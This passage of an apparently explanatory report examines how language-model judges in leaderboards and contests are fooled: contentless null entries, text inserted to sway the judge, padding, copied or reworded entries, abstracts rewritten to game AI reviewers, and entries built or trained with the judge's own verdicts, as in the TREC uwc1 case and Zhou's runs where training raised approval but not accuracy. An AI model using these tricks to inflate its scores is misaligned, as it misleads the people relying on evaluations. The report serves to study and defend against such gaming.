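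In GPT-4o's worst case, the judge passes 53.6% of contentless answers (k = 0.536). If it passes 5% of ordinary wrong answers (w = 0.05), the null entry beats every participant that gets fewer than 51% of the answers right. If it passed ordinary wrong answers as often as contentless ones (w = k), the null entry would be last, although the scores would be badly inflated.

The last two judges in the table show how training reduces false passes. Both are versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers. For the last one, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and marked as wrong. None of these sentences was among the ten test texts. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading, which reduced false passes from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples reduced them further, to 0.1%.

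A judge could also reach 0% false passes by rejecting every answer. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the fewest false passes of its family, but it agreed poorly with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.10. The retrained 7B judge had a kappa of 0.90, up from 0.80 before any of the training, so its resistance did not come from failing good answers.

Leaving the question out of the prompt helped in some subjects. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its false passes fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A plausible explanation for the mathematics results is that when a judge sees a problem it can solve, it compares the reference with its own solution, finds that they match, and overlooks the response.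 But the researchers point out that answers to many open questions can't be graded without the question.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### How much depends on the prompt and the judge

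Text addressed to the judge can also sway its verdict. Li and colleagues tested such text, along with empty and repeated answers, in a framework called RobustJudge. They applied 15 manipulations to deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, and measured whether the judge raised its score or chose the poor answer over a good reference answer. One manipulation replaced the answer with an empty one, and another repeated a translation 128 times. A combination of several kinds of inserted text was the most effective manipulation on all three measures for all four judges in the main comparison.

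The scoring measure is a poor guide to empty answers in particular. It counts a manipulation as successful if

0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in the answer's measured quality) > 0

where the judge scores from 1 to 10 and a separate program rates quality from 0 to 1. Suppose blanking an answer lowers its measured quality from 0.5 to 0.2, and the judge lowers its score from 2 to 1, the minimum. The formula gives −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, which counts as a success, although the judge gave the blank the worst score available. For a null entry, the plain score or rank is more informative.

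The judge's prompt can strongly affect the outcome of pairwise comparisons. Li and colleagues applied one text-based manipulation to translations and judged them with four prompt templates. The table gives the share of verdicts in which the judge did not choose the reference answer.

| Judge | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google template | Optimised template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
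| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

No existing template was best for every judge. With the Arena-Hard template, Llama was immune to these answers, while Mistral was fooled by almost all of them. The researchers built the optimised template by changing one component of the prompt at a time and keeping whatever reduced failures. They conclude that it consistently outperforms the others, but it did worse than all three existing templates with OpenChat, the judge they had used to develop it.

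These figures probably include errors unrelated to manipulation, because the comparison has no column for unaltered poor answers. With the plain template, Mistral failed in 37.5%, 40.8% and 42.5% of cases under three manipulations. A judge that always chose the same position would fail in 50% of cases, so position bias may explain much of Mistral's failure rate.

Using a stronger judge did not guarantee protection either. Across seven manipulations in the scoring format, the average success rate was 62% against JudgeLM-13B (a small model trained for judging), 71% against GPT-4o, 83% against GPT-5 and 92% against gpt-oss-120b. The 83% overstates the damage to GPT-5's scores, because the success rate includes even tiny shifts and those scores moved relatively little when a manipulation succeeded.

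Li and colleagues also padded one flawed answer with repetitive, irrelevant text and submitted it to PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud. The overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the padding grew. A second version of the service gave the answer about 1 at two of the lengths and about 8 at 2,000 characters. This was only one answer, and Li and colleagues had already reworked it using the service's scores, but the erratic results suggest that anyone testing padding should try several lengths.

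### No retest on the judges of 2026

Nobody appears to have published results from testing the 2024 null entries or the ten contentless texts on judges released in 2026. The failure rates above therefore apply to older models, and current ones may do much better or have different weaknesses.

The closest studies from 2026 address related questions. Usami and colleagues cite the null-entry study, but their blank-answer test had the judge compare blanks with each other, not with real answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on an AI coach for dental hygiene, tested whether judges notice truncated answers. It also found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of six test conditions. All of those answers may have deserved full marks. A null entry would have settled this, because full marks for a blank would have shown that the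 score was meaningless.

The benchmarks seem to have responded by adding a label rather than changing their rules. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, Xiaosen Zheng (xszheng2020 on GitHub, 2024) asked AlpacaEval to list the null entry. A maintainer replied that he would normally refuse such a submission but saw value in telling people about the problem. He accepted it on 23 October 2024, on condition that its name included "(adversarial)" and that the full text was available to readers. No one in the discussion mentioned any change to the rules for other participants.

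According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, the maintainers last updated the leaderboard on 27 December 2024, and the null entry still has the highest score. They added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but the published ranking still uses the judge that the null entry fooled. Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench show no sign of a rule change either.

### Planting a null entry in one's own ranking

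An organiser can easily run this test on any current judge, because no model is needed to write the entries. A blank answer and the single word "Solution" cover the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. A fixed, well-written paragraph on an unrelated subject, about as long as a typical answer, tests whether the judge rewards fluency and length. The hardest null entry to spot consists of a strong participant's answers shuffled among the questions, so that each is a good answer to a different question. The organiser should first read the shuffled answers and replace any that happen to fit. If this entry then finishes above a genuine participant, the judge is probably grading style without checking relevance.

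The organiser must run the planted entries through the same software as the others, with the same prompt, in both orders, and with neutral names. The organiser should also check that nothing in a participant's text can be mistaken for part of the judge's prompt, because the 86.5% result relied on that weakness. Putting markers around the answer may not prevent this. When Li and colleagues tried it, manipulations succeeded slightly more often.

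Suppose ten genuine participants and one null entry answer 200 questions. If the null entry wins no comparisons, its true win rate against any one participant could still be as high as 1.5%. Pooling all ten opponents gives 2,000 comparisons, but they are not independent, because a question the judge gets wrong against one opponent may also go wrong against the others. If the null entry wins 30 of its 200 comparisons against one participant, the organiser should read those 30 before looking at the ranking. They may share a subject, as Claude's failures on mathematics did.

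A participant that loses every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry score, because lowering its score always makes the recorded verdicts more probable. The program may therefore report an arbitrary large negative number or fail to finish. If the null entry wins a few comparisons, it lowers the scores of the participants it beat. The organiser can avoid both problems by calculating the published scores without the planted entries, then repeating the calculation with them included to see where they rank.

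Missing verdicts can also distort the result. A judge may decline to grade a blank answer, and if the program drops that comparison, the null entry's rank depends only on the comparisons the judge decided. In the dental study, missing scores were concentrated among particular judges and criteria and, for one judge, among longer prompts, which padded answers would produce. The organiser should count missing verdicts on null entries separately and check whether treating them as losses changes the rank.

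To test padding, the organiser enters a genuine participant twice, once with its own answers and once with those answers lengthened by restating their points. The judge should compare the two entries directly on every question. If it picks a winner in 100 of those comparisons, the padded version must win at least 61 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The change in rank also matters because a judge that is neutral between the two versions may still prefer the padded one to a rival's concise answer.

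## Entering copied work

A judge that receives only the answers can't verify who produced them. If a participant forwards every question to a stronger model and submits the replies as its own, it should rank about where the stronger model would. If the stronger model is also in the ranking and the copies are exact, the judge receives the same text from both, so their results against the other participants should differ only by noise.

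A judge can correctly rate answers copied from a stronger model and still credit the wrong participant. Human graders who didn't know who wrote the answers would rank them in the same place, so comparing the judge's ranking with theirs wouldn't reveal the problem. This misleads people who choose the participant because of its rank and then get answers from a weaker model. If the participant openly keeps using the stronger model, they get what they expected, and many honest products work this way.

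When a judge has to assess originality, failing to notice copying also makes its verdict on the text wrong. Most of the published evidence comes from assessments of originality in research proposals or papers written by models.

### Copying that earlier reviewers missed

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them, all proposals on topics the experts knew well. Two earlier projects had published the other 14 to showcase their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. The researchers then checked the high scores by emailing the people who wrote the supposed sources.

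Eighteen documents (36%) ended up with a 4 or 5. The source authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of all documents), and the researchers could not reach the source authors for the other six. Five of the 12 were among the 14 published examples, so the earlier projects had unknowingly showcased copied work.

Human reviewers had read some of those examples and missed the copying. One proposal followed an existing paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi think the earlier reviewers missed the match because they were asked to score novelty and feasibility, not to search for a source. Without knowledge of the original, a human reviewer or a model judge has only an unfamiliar term and a sensible method to assess.

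Telling experts to assume plagiarism risks inflating their scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The experts examined no human-written proposals, so the study can't show whether models copy more than people do. But nobody had told these systems to copy, so an organiser could receive copied work from a participant who believes it is original.

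### What a detector needs to see

To test automatic detection, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Two models then tried to detect the copying under three conditions. In the first, the model received the copy and its source and only had to compare them. In the second, it received only the copy and had to recall the source from its training. In the third, it could search Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and compare the copy with what it found.

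| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| The copy and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |

GPT-4o may have scored better from memory because it had written the copies. The gap between the first and last rows comes mostly from failed searches. If each model compared texts equally well in both conditions, Claude's searches found the source about 58% of the time (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o's about 77%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 copies they received.

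Every document in this test was a copy, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 recent papers in four ways each, from a change of voice to a rewrite that starts from a different theory. Each detector compared each of the 380 resulting proposals with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. The researchers then removed the original from the pool and ran the detectors again, so that the right verdict was to accept. They also tried 400 model-written ideas that later papers had at least partly carried out, none of which was in the pool.

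| Detector | Rejected, original in pool (of 380) | Rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Check by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |

The last two detectors caught every copy, but the one by Si and colleagues did so by rejecting nearly everything. ClaimNov, the researchers' own detector, splits a proposal into a few claims, finds the closest claims in the pool, rates how fully they cover the new ones, and gives these comparisons to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a verdict. Its advantage over CoI-Agent is small. Both had an easy search because the source was one of about 20 papers. The model that wrote the disguises also judged them.

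ClaimNov also accepts partly copied work by design. When Liu and colleagues inserted one contribution from an existing paper into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov accepted 91 and ranked the right source first for only 25. Accepting partial copying suits science, where most work builds on earlier work, but a participant could exploit this.

Searching a large collection has improved too. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to find the sources of 200 machine-written papers among 100,000 articles. Each paper merged two to four real ones. The best system put 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages. The organisers favoured papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, so a careful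 copier would be harder to catch. Because every paper in the contest had sources to find, the results don't show how often such a system would accuse an innocent author.

Once a search has produced a suspect, a detector can measure how much the suspected source helps a language model to predict the document. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, use this idea. If L(P) is the number of bits the model needs to encode document P, and L(P | S) is the number it needs when it also has source S, then

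gain = L(P) − L(P | S)

A source with nothing in common with the document gives almost no gain, while a true source can give a large gain even when few phrases match. On pairs of documents from the previous year's contest, 92% of the pairs the method flagged as copied were copies, and it caught 97% of all the copies.

If the copied answers in a ranking came from another participant, the organiser already has the source and only has to compare texts, which is the easy case. If they came from a model outside the ranking, the organiser can collect answers to the same questions from the leading public models and compare those too, but this doesn't help if the source is a private model.

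Asking a general judge whether a work is original is a poor substitute for these checks. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on research ideas whose originality human reviewers had agreed on, and on model-written ideas. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Giving the judges five abstracts of related work helped little. The abstracts changed the judges' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) by −2.0 to +5.2 points on the mixture of human and model-written ideas.

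### Can a reworded copy beat the original?

Rewording a copied answer may help it win as well as hide its source. In earlier experiments, the edits that disguised a judge's own answers usually made them less likely to win, but a copier can look for wording that the judge ranks higher.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the RobustJudge study) used a program to rewrite the abstracts of research papers so that a reviewer model would score the papers higher. In each of five rounds, a model wrote four new versions of the abstract, the reviewer model scored the paper several times with each version, and the program kept the best version if it beat the current one. One strategy kept the exact meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerated the paper's claims.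 Only the abstract changed, which was about 3.5% of the text, and the process cost about $1 per paper.

The main results come from 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. An attempt counted as successful if the average rating across eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. With the best of the three strategies, about 38% of papers succeeded. Ratings for the successful papers rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

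The average benefit to someone who tries this is smaller than those figures suggest. If the unsuccessful papers gained nothing, the average over all papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT. Some successes are also luck, since three attempts at a 5% threshold could succeed by chance on up to 15% of papers, but there is still a real effect. It was weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where writing a new abstract succeeded with four papers for Gemini and one for GPT. Those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of the reviewer model's input.

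A reworded copy could therefore finish above its source, although the experiment included no copied papers and no ranking. The gains also came from searching for wording that the reviewer scored highly, which ordinary paraphrasing does not involve. The 38% includes the exaggerated abstracts, which change what a paper claims as well as how it reads. How much a higher rating improves a participant's rank also depends on how far apart the participants' ratings are.

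Other studies suggest that how claims are framed matters more than which words are used. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested 4,200 rewritten papers and found that AI reviewers were influenced most by how the evidence was presented and how strongly the papers claimed novelty. Technical vocabulary and sentence complexity had much smaller or less stable effects. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), changes to presentation raised the score by at least one point in 75.1% of attempts, and by 1.21 points on average. These changes went well beyond rewording and included longer lists of contributions and more discussion of the results.

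*Review Arcade* (2026) found much smaller effects. Superficial edits raised AI review scores only in some situations. Even when the researchers let the model invent evidence, scores rose significantly only among rejected papers, not across the whole set, and the rise was small. Rejected papers were also the easiest to improve in the experiment on abstracts. If the same holds for rankings, a copier may gain more from rewording a mediocre participant's answers than from rewording the best participant's.

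### When citing a source costs points

A copier can also gain by leaving out the source. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, argue that a judge that reads only the final text may reward an idea for hiding earlier work and penalise one for citing it. They noticed this in a pilot with three starting ideas. One system had to name the evidence behind each revision, while a rival had no search tool and made bolder, unchecked claims. The judge gave the rival more credit for novelty and held the first system's citations against it. In one case, it objected that a paper "which B [the first system] cites itself" had already reported the main hypothesis.

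Three ideas are too few to measure how often this happens. The two systems also differed in other ways, as the rival generated more than twice as much text. In a larger experiment, for each of 26 early research ideas, Li and Chen paired the version that the authors later developed with a rewrite that a model produced in one attempt. The judge preferred the authors' version on novelty in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3. On overall quality, it preferred the authors' version in only 13 pairs and the untested rewrite in 10.

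Giving the judge a search tool changed the novelty result to 13 against 9. The authors' claims were specific enough for the search to find similar recent work, but some of the rewrite's claims were too vague to match anything and so looked new. The change is too small to rule out chance, but it points to a flaw in using search to check originality. A judge may mark down a precise, honest proposal because the search finds similar work, and miss the same overlap in a vague copy. Li and Chen recommend that the judge record a claim as unsupported when the search finds nothing to compare it with.

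The 26 rewrites are evidence of what such a judge rewards, but none was a deliberate copy, so they don't show how copies would rank. An organiser could test directly whether the judge rewards leaving out citations by submitting the same proposal with and without its references to earlier work and comparing the novelty scores.

### Planting copies in a ranking

No published test appears to add exact, lightly reworded and fully reworded copies of an entry to a model-judged ranking and report where the copies finish. The closest is in Liu and Zhai (2026), *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. They had GPT-5 mini compare research papers in pairs in small tournaments, then added a copy of one paper, a paraphrase of it or an unrelated paper.

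The original fell by an average of 0.8 to 1.1 places after the exact copy entered, 1.0 to 1.5 after the paraphrase and 1.0 to 1.7 after the unrelated paper. The tournament therefore showed no special sensitivity to copying. This is unsurprising because the prompt was about which paper a conference had accepted, not which was original, and any additional competitor can push a paper down. Liu and Zhai report only the original's rank, so it is unclear whether the paraphrase finished above it.

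An organiser can run the missing test in an existing ranking by entering three copies of a participant near the middle, which has room to move up or down. The first copy repeats the participant's answers exactly, and the second replaces a few words in each sentence. For the third, a model that is neither the judge nor a participant rewrites every sentence but keeps the facts, steps and conclusions. The organiser should check a sample of these rewrites, because a lost step or a corrected mistake would change the quality of the answer.

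| Entry | Expected rank for answer quality | Expected rank for originality | If the quality rank differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same as the original | Below all original work | Noise, or a fault in the procedure |
| Lightly reworded copy | Same as the original | Below all original work | The judge reacts to small changes of wording |
| Fully reworded copy | Same, or slightly lower if detail is lost | Below all original work | A higher rank suggests that the judge rewards style |

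The originality column works only if the judge can see the original and can tell that it came first. Otherwise the judge has no basis for ranking the copy lower.

For the quality ranking, each copy should replace the original in a separate run, under a neutral name. Entering all the copies together would add several near-duplicates, which can affect other participants' scores. The exact copy is the control, because any change in its rank shows how far a participant can move when its answers stay the same. A reworded copy has to move further than that to suggest that the rewording affected its rank. Several exact-copy runs estimate the usual movement better than one.

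Ranks can hide small differences, so the judge should also compare each reworded copy directly with the original, as in the padding test. If the judge picks a winner on 150 of 200 questions, the reworded copy must win at least 88 of those 150, or 59%, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is a gap of about 0.35 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a smaller advantage could go undetected and still change the order of a close leaderboard. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54% requires about 1,200 comparisons with a winner.

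### Finding the copier

The planted copies can also test a similarity checker. The organiser runs it on every pair of participants and sees whether it flags the copies and no honest pairs. Simple tools may be enough to detect answers copied whole. Liu and Zhai tested two novelty measures based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. When they added an exact copy or a paraphrase of a paper to the comparison pool, the paper's novelty score fell in at least 97% of cases. When they scattered a quarter of its claims among other papers, the score fell in only 66% of cases with one measure and 53% with the other, where chance would give 50%.

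Honest participants often give similar answers, especially to factual questions, so the checker should compare each pair's similarity with what is usual for that question. Long, open-ended answers provide better evidence, as do unusual mistakes that two participants share. The checker can also look for matching figures. The organisers of the 2026 plagiarism contest noticed that models rarely change figures when they paraphrase, and built a simple detector on this.

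Even a low rate of false alarms can add up in a large ranking. Thirty participants make 435 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 1.5% of honest pairs would raise six or seven false alarms. A match should therefore lead to an investigation, not automatic removal. A match also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both participants used the same outside model.

A classifier that recognises each model's style can help trace copied answers to their source. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple word-frequency methods identify which model wrote an anonymous Chatbot Arena answer with very high accuracy. An organiser could train a classifier on answers from known models and check whether a new participant's answers match the style of any of them. Thorough rewording would probably make the classifier less accurate, and a participant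 trained on another model's output might resemble that model without copying any answers.

The strongest evidence comes from controlling how the answers are produced. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, lists verified and unverified results on separate leaderboards. Its maintainers try to reproduce a submission's results if the participant asks, and those they can reproduce go on the main leaderboard.

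For language models, reproducing the answers is enough only if the organiser runs the model on its own machines, with no outside connection. If the organiser sends questions to the participant's online service, the service can pass the check by forwarding them to the same stronger model every time. Many companies won't hand over their models, and logs from their own servers prove little because the companies control them. The organiser can still rank such answers, but should list the entry as a service whose answers come from an unverified source.

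## Entering answers built with the judge's own signal

A participant that writes all its own answers can still rank too high if it writes several drafts of each, has the judge grade them, and submits the one with the best grade. The same can happen if it trains its model on the judge's verdicts or on text the judge wrote. *Circularity* means using the same judge, or a similar one, both to build an entry and to grade it. Participants may do this without intending to cheat, because using a model to choose between drafts is an ordinary way to improve answers.

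Whether the answers improve or only the score does depends on the judge's mistakes. Suppose a share a of the participant's drafts are correct, and the judge passes a share t of correct drafts and a share f of wrong ones. The pass rate for single drafts is

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

If the participant writes k independent drafts per question and submits one that passes, its pass rate rises to

1 − (1 − p)^k

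The table shows the effect of four drafts when 20% are correct and the judge passes 95% of correct ones.

| Judge | Pass rate, one draft | Correct, one draft | Pass rate, best of four | Correct, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 5% of wrong drafts | 23% | 20% | 65% | 54% |
| Passes 65% of wrong drafts | 71% | 20% | 99% | 27% |

Most of the gain is real with the strict judge, but with the lenient judge the participant looks almost perfect even though nearly three quarters of its answers are wrong. A second pass from the same judge adds almost no information, because nearly every submitted draft has already passed once.

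In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them itself. Choosing the program it rated highest, instead of taking one at random, raised the model's approval rate from about 47% to 88%. The share of programs that passed the problems' tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### The TREC 2024 search contest

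The best-documented case in a real contest comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares search systems on shared queries. In one 2024 contest, participants submitted a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model, graded the relevance of each passage, and human assessors graded passages for 27 of the queries. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reported a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the system rankings based on UMBRELA's grades and those based on human grades, and concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace human ones.

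Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, and their evidence included uwc1, an entry built to exploit the automatic judge. Its team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 ordinary search runs and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the top-graded passages in pairs. The team ordered the final list by these comparisons, then by the grades, and broke remaining ties using the original search runs. The team used an earlier prompt written for the same purpose as UMBRELA's, not UMBRELA's own.

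The entry, uwc1, finished 5th with UMBRELA as judge and 28th with the human assessors. The contest had no version of uwc1 without GPT-4o's verdicts, so the 23-place gap can't all be attributed to circularity. The team's other entry, uwc2, can be compared with the organisers' baseline, because it reordered the baseline's list using a similar prompt. The reordering raised the baseline from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th with the human assessors, so both judged it an improvement.

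### How a tau of 0.89 could hide it

Tau counts every pair of systems equally, and 75 systems make 2,775 pairs. Moving one system 23 places reverses 23 of them, which lowers tau by less than 0.02. Many of the other pairs were easy to order because one system was much worse than the other.

When Clarke and Dietz left out the systems that the human assessors ranked lower, agreement between the two rankings fell to about 0.85 among the top 60 and 0.51 among the top 20, where they disagreed on roughly 47 of the 190 pairs of systems. UMBRELA's top system ranked fifth with the human assessors, whose own top system ranked sixth with UMBRELA. Disagreement among the top systems matters most because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

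Some of the fall would have happened with any judge, since systems of similar quality are harder to rank. Upadhyay and colleagues did not have a second group of assessors rank the systems, so nobody knows how closely two human rankings would have agreed on the top 20.

### If every system used the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would have happened if all participants had used UMBRELA. They reordered each submitted list by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order among passages with equal grades, and scored the new lists with the same grades.

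The contest's measure, NDCG, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of a list. In its simplest form, it adds up

grade ÷ log₂(position + 1)

over the list and divides the total by that of the best possible order. Suppose UMBRELA gives three passages grades of 3, 2 and 0, and a person gives them 1, 3 and 0. Ordered by UMBRELA's grades, the list gets a perfect 1.00 from UMBRELA. The person's grades give it (1 + 3/1.585) ÷ (3 + 1/1.585) = 0.80. A system that sorts by the judge's grades can lose points with that judge only by failing to find relevant passages in the first place.

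In the simulation, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human assessors' grades. Agreement between the two rankings also fell.

| Systems compared | Pairs | Tau, original lists | Tau, reordered lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 1,770 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 190 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 105 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | 45 | not reported | 0.38 |
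| Top 5 | 10 | not reported | −0.40 |

The correlation of −0.40 is the most striking figure, but it is the weakest evidence because it comes from only five systems. The rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs, and two unrelated rankings of five systems would do at least that badly 24% of the time. Among the top 20, reordering lowered the correlation by only 0.07. The drop from 0.85 to 0.63 among the top 60 is much better evidence that the ranking deteriorated.

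That drop could also have occurred because reordering every list with the same grades makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are hard to rank whoever judges them. If a system's score varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 27 queries has a standard error of about 0.04. That is as large as the whole range of those twelve systems' scores, from 0.68 to 0.72, so the human order of the systems may be largely chance.

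### The case for the automatic judge

Upadhyay and colleagues had good reasons for their conclusion. The queries were new, so the judge could not have seen human grades for them in training. They also tried two methods that required less work from human assessors, in which UMBRELA either filtered the passages first or suggested grades for people to correct. Neither method agreed better with the fully human ranking than UMBRELA alone did, so the added human work seemed to bring no benefit. A model can also grade passages for all 301 queries, whereas the human assessors covered only 27.

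Averaging over more queries reduces the effect of random errors. The tau between UMBRELA and the assessors averaged only 0.553 on single queries, but rose to 0.89 when each system's score covered all the queries. Averaging can't remove an error that favours the same participant every time, as a judge's error does when that participant used the judge to build its entry.

In the simulation, the lists also generally scored higher with the human assessors after UMBRELA reordered them. TREC allows participants to reorder their results with any automatic method, including the judge's own, and using the judge's method is often sensible. UMBRELA may therefore be a good component for a search system but a poor way to compare systems that contain it.

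The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the organisers continued to use both human and automatic judging and published the results side by side. Human judging covered 22 queries and only three submissions from each group. Participants now openly imitate the automatic judge. One prompt in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) instructs the model to act as a strict UMBRELA reranker.

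### Newer tests of circularity

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a participant gains from knowing different parts of the judging process. Their system, Crucible, writes reports with citations. The judge, AutoArgue, uses a Llama model to check whether each sentence contains facts from a list that human assessors compiled and whether the cited source supports the sentence. The test covered 19 report requests.

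In the first condition, Crucible ran AutoArgue's prompts on its own sentences and dropped those that failed. The share of supported citations rose by 18 to 20%. In the second, it also received the assessors' list of facts, and its scores reached 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures. These scores are an upper limit because a real participant would have to guess the list, although Crucible generated some of the list's questions without seeing it.

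The researchers themselves compared two of the reports, one from the basic system and one from the system with both advantages, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the filtered citations more faithful. In a larger comparison, from a TREC 2025 contest that used AutoArgue's procedure, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another TREC contest that year, human assessors gave the team's methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The reports were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the automatic scores left almost no room to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

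A participant can also benefit from circularity without having seen the judge's prompt. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used each of eight programs that reorder search results to judge all eight. Each rated its own results highest, followed by those of programs from the same family. The preference for its own results is close to a mathematical necessity, since a program that marks its top-scored passages as relevant has already put them at the top of its list, so the preference for the same family is more informative. The programs also matched or beat UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors in roughly 40 to 50% of comparisons, which supports Clarke and Dietz's view that judging relevance and ranking by relevance are the same task.

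Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) also found a preference shared across model families in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They compared search lists ordered by language models with an "oracle" list ordered by human assessors' grades. On the 2019 queries, the oracle scored 0.89 with those grades, and a list ordered by a Google T5 model scored 0.73. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the oracle scored 0.86 and the T5 list 0.92. The oracle's lead with human grades is circular, because the same grades determined its order. But the T5 list wasn't ordered by Gemini's grades, so its lead suggests that different language models judge relevance similarly to each other and differently from people. T5 and Gemini both come from Google, so the result is weak evidence about judges from other companies.

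### Training against a judge

Training the participant's model on the judge's verdicts changes what it writes, unlike choosing between drafts, which leaves the model unchanged. Zhou's main experiment, from July 2026, measured the effect of this training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. It was then trained to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the whole cycle ran twice.

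To test whether the answers had really improved, Zhou used a *hidden answer check*, a program that compared the model's final number with the correct one on 1,319 other questions. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this comparison, so the model could learn to do better on the check only by getting more answers right.

During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 0.51 before training because the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers, a share that training raised to 91%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose slightly and the gap hardly changed, so the gap widened in the first run because of training on the judge's verdicts.

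Zhou's test conditions were severe because the model had to answer in a short format without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low on questions it could otherwise solve. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so an accurate participant has little to gain. When the model could reason first, it got about 84% right before training, and the gap after training was 0.09. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

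### Why three judges still accepted 55% of the errors

Zhou then gave the answers to a panel of three models from different companies and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. Only the Qwen judge had been used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted for one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
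| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

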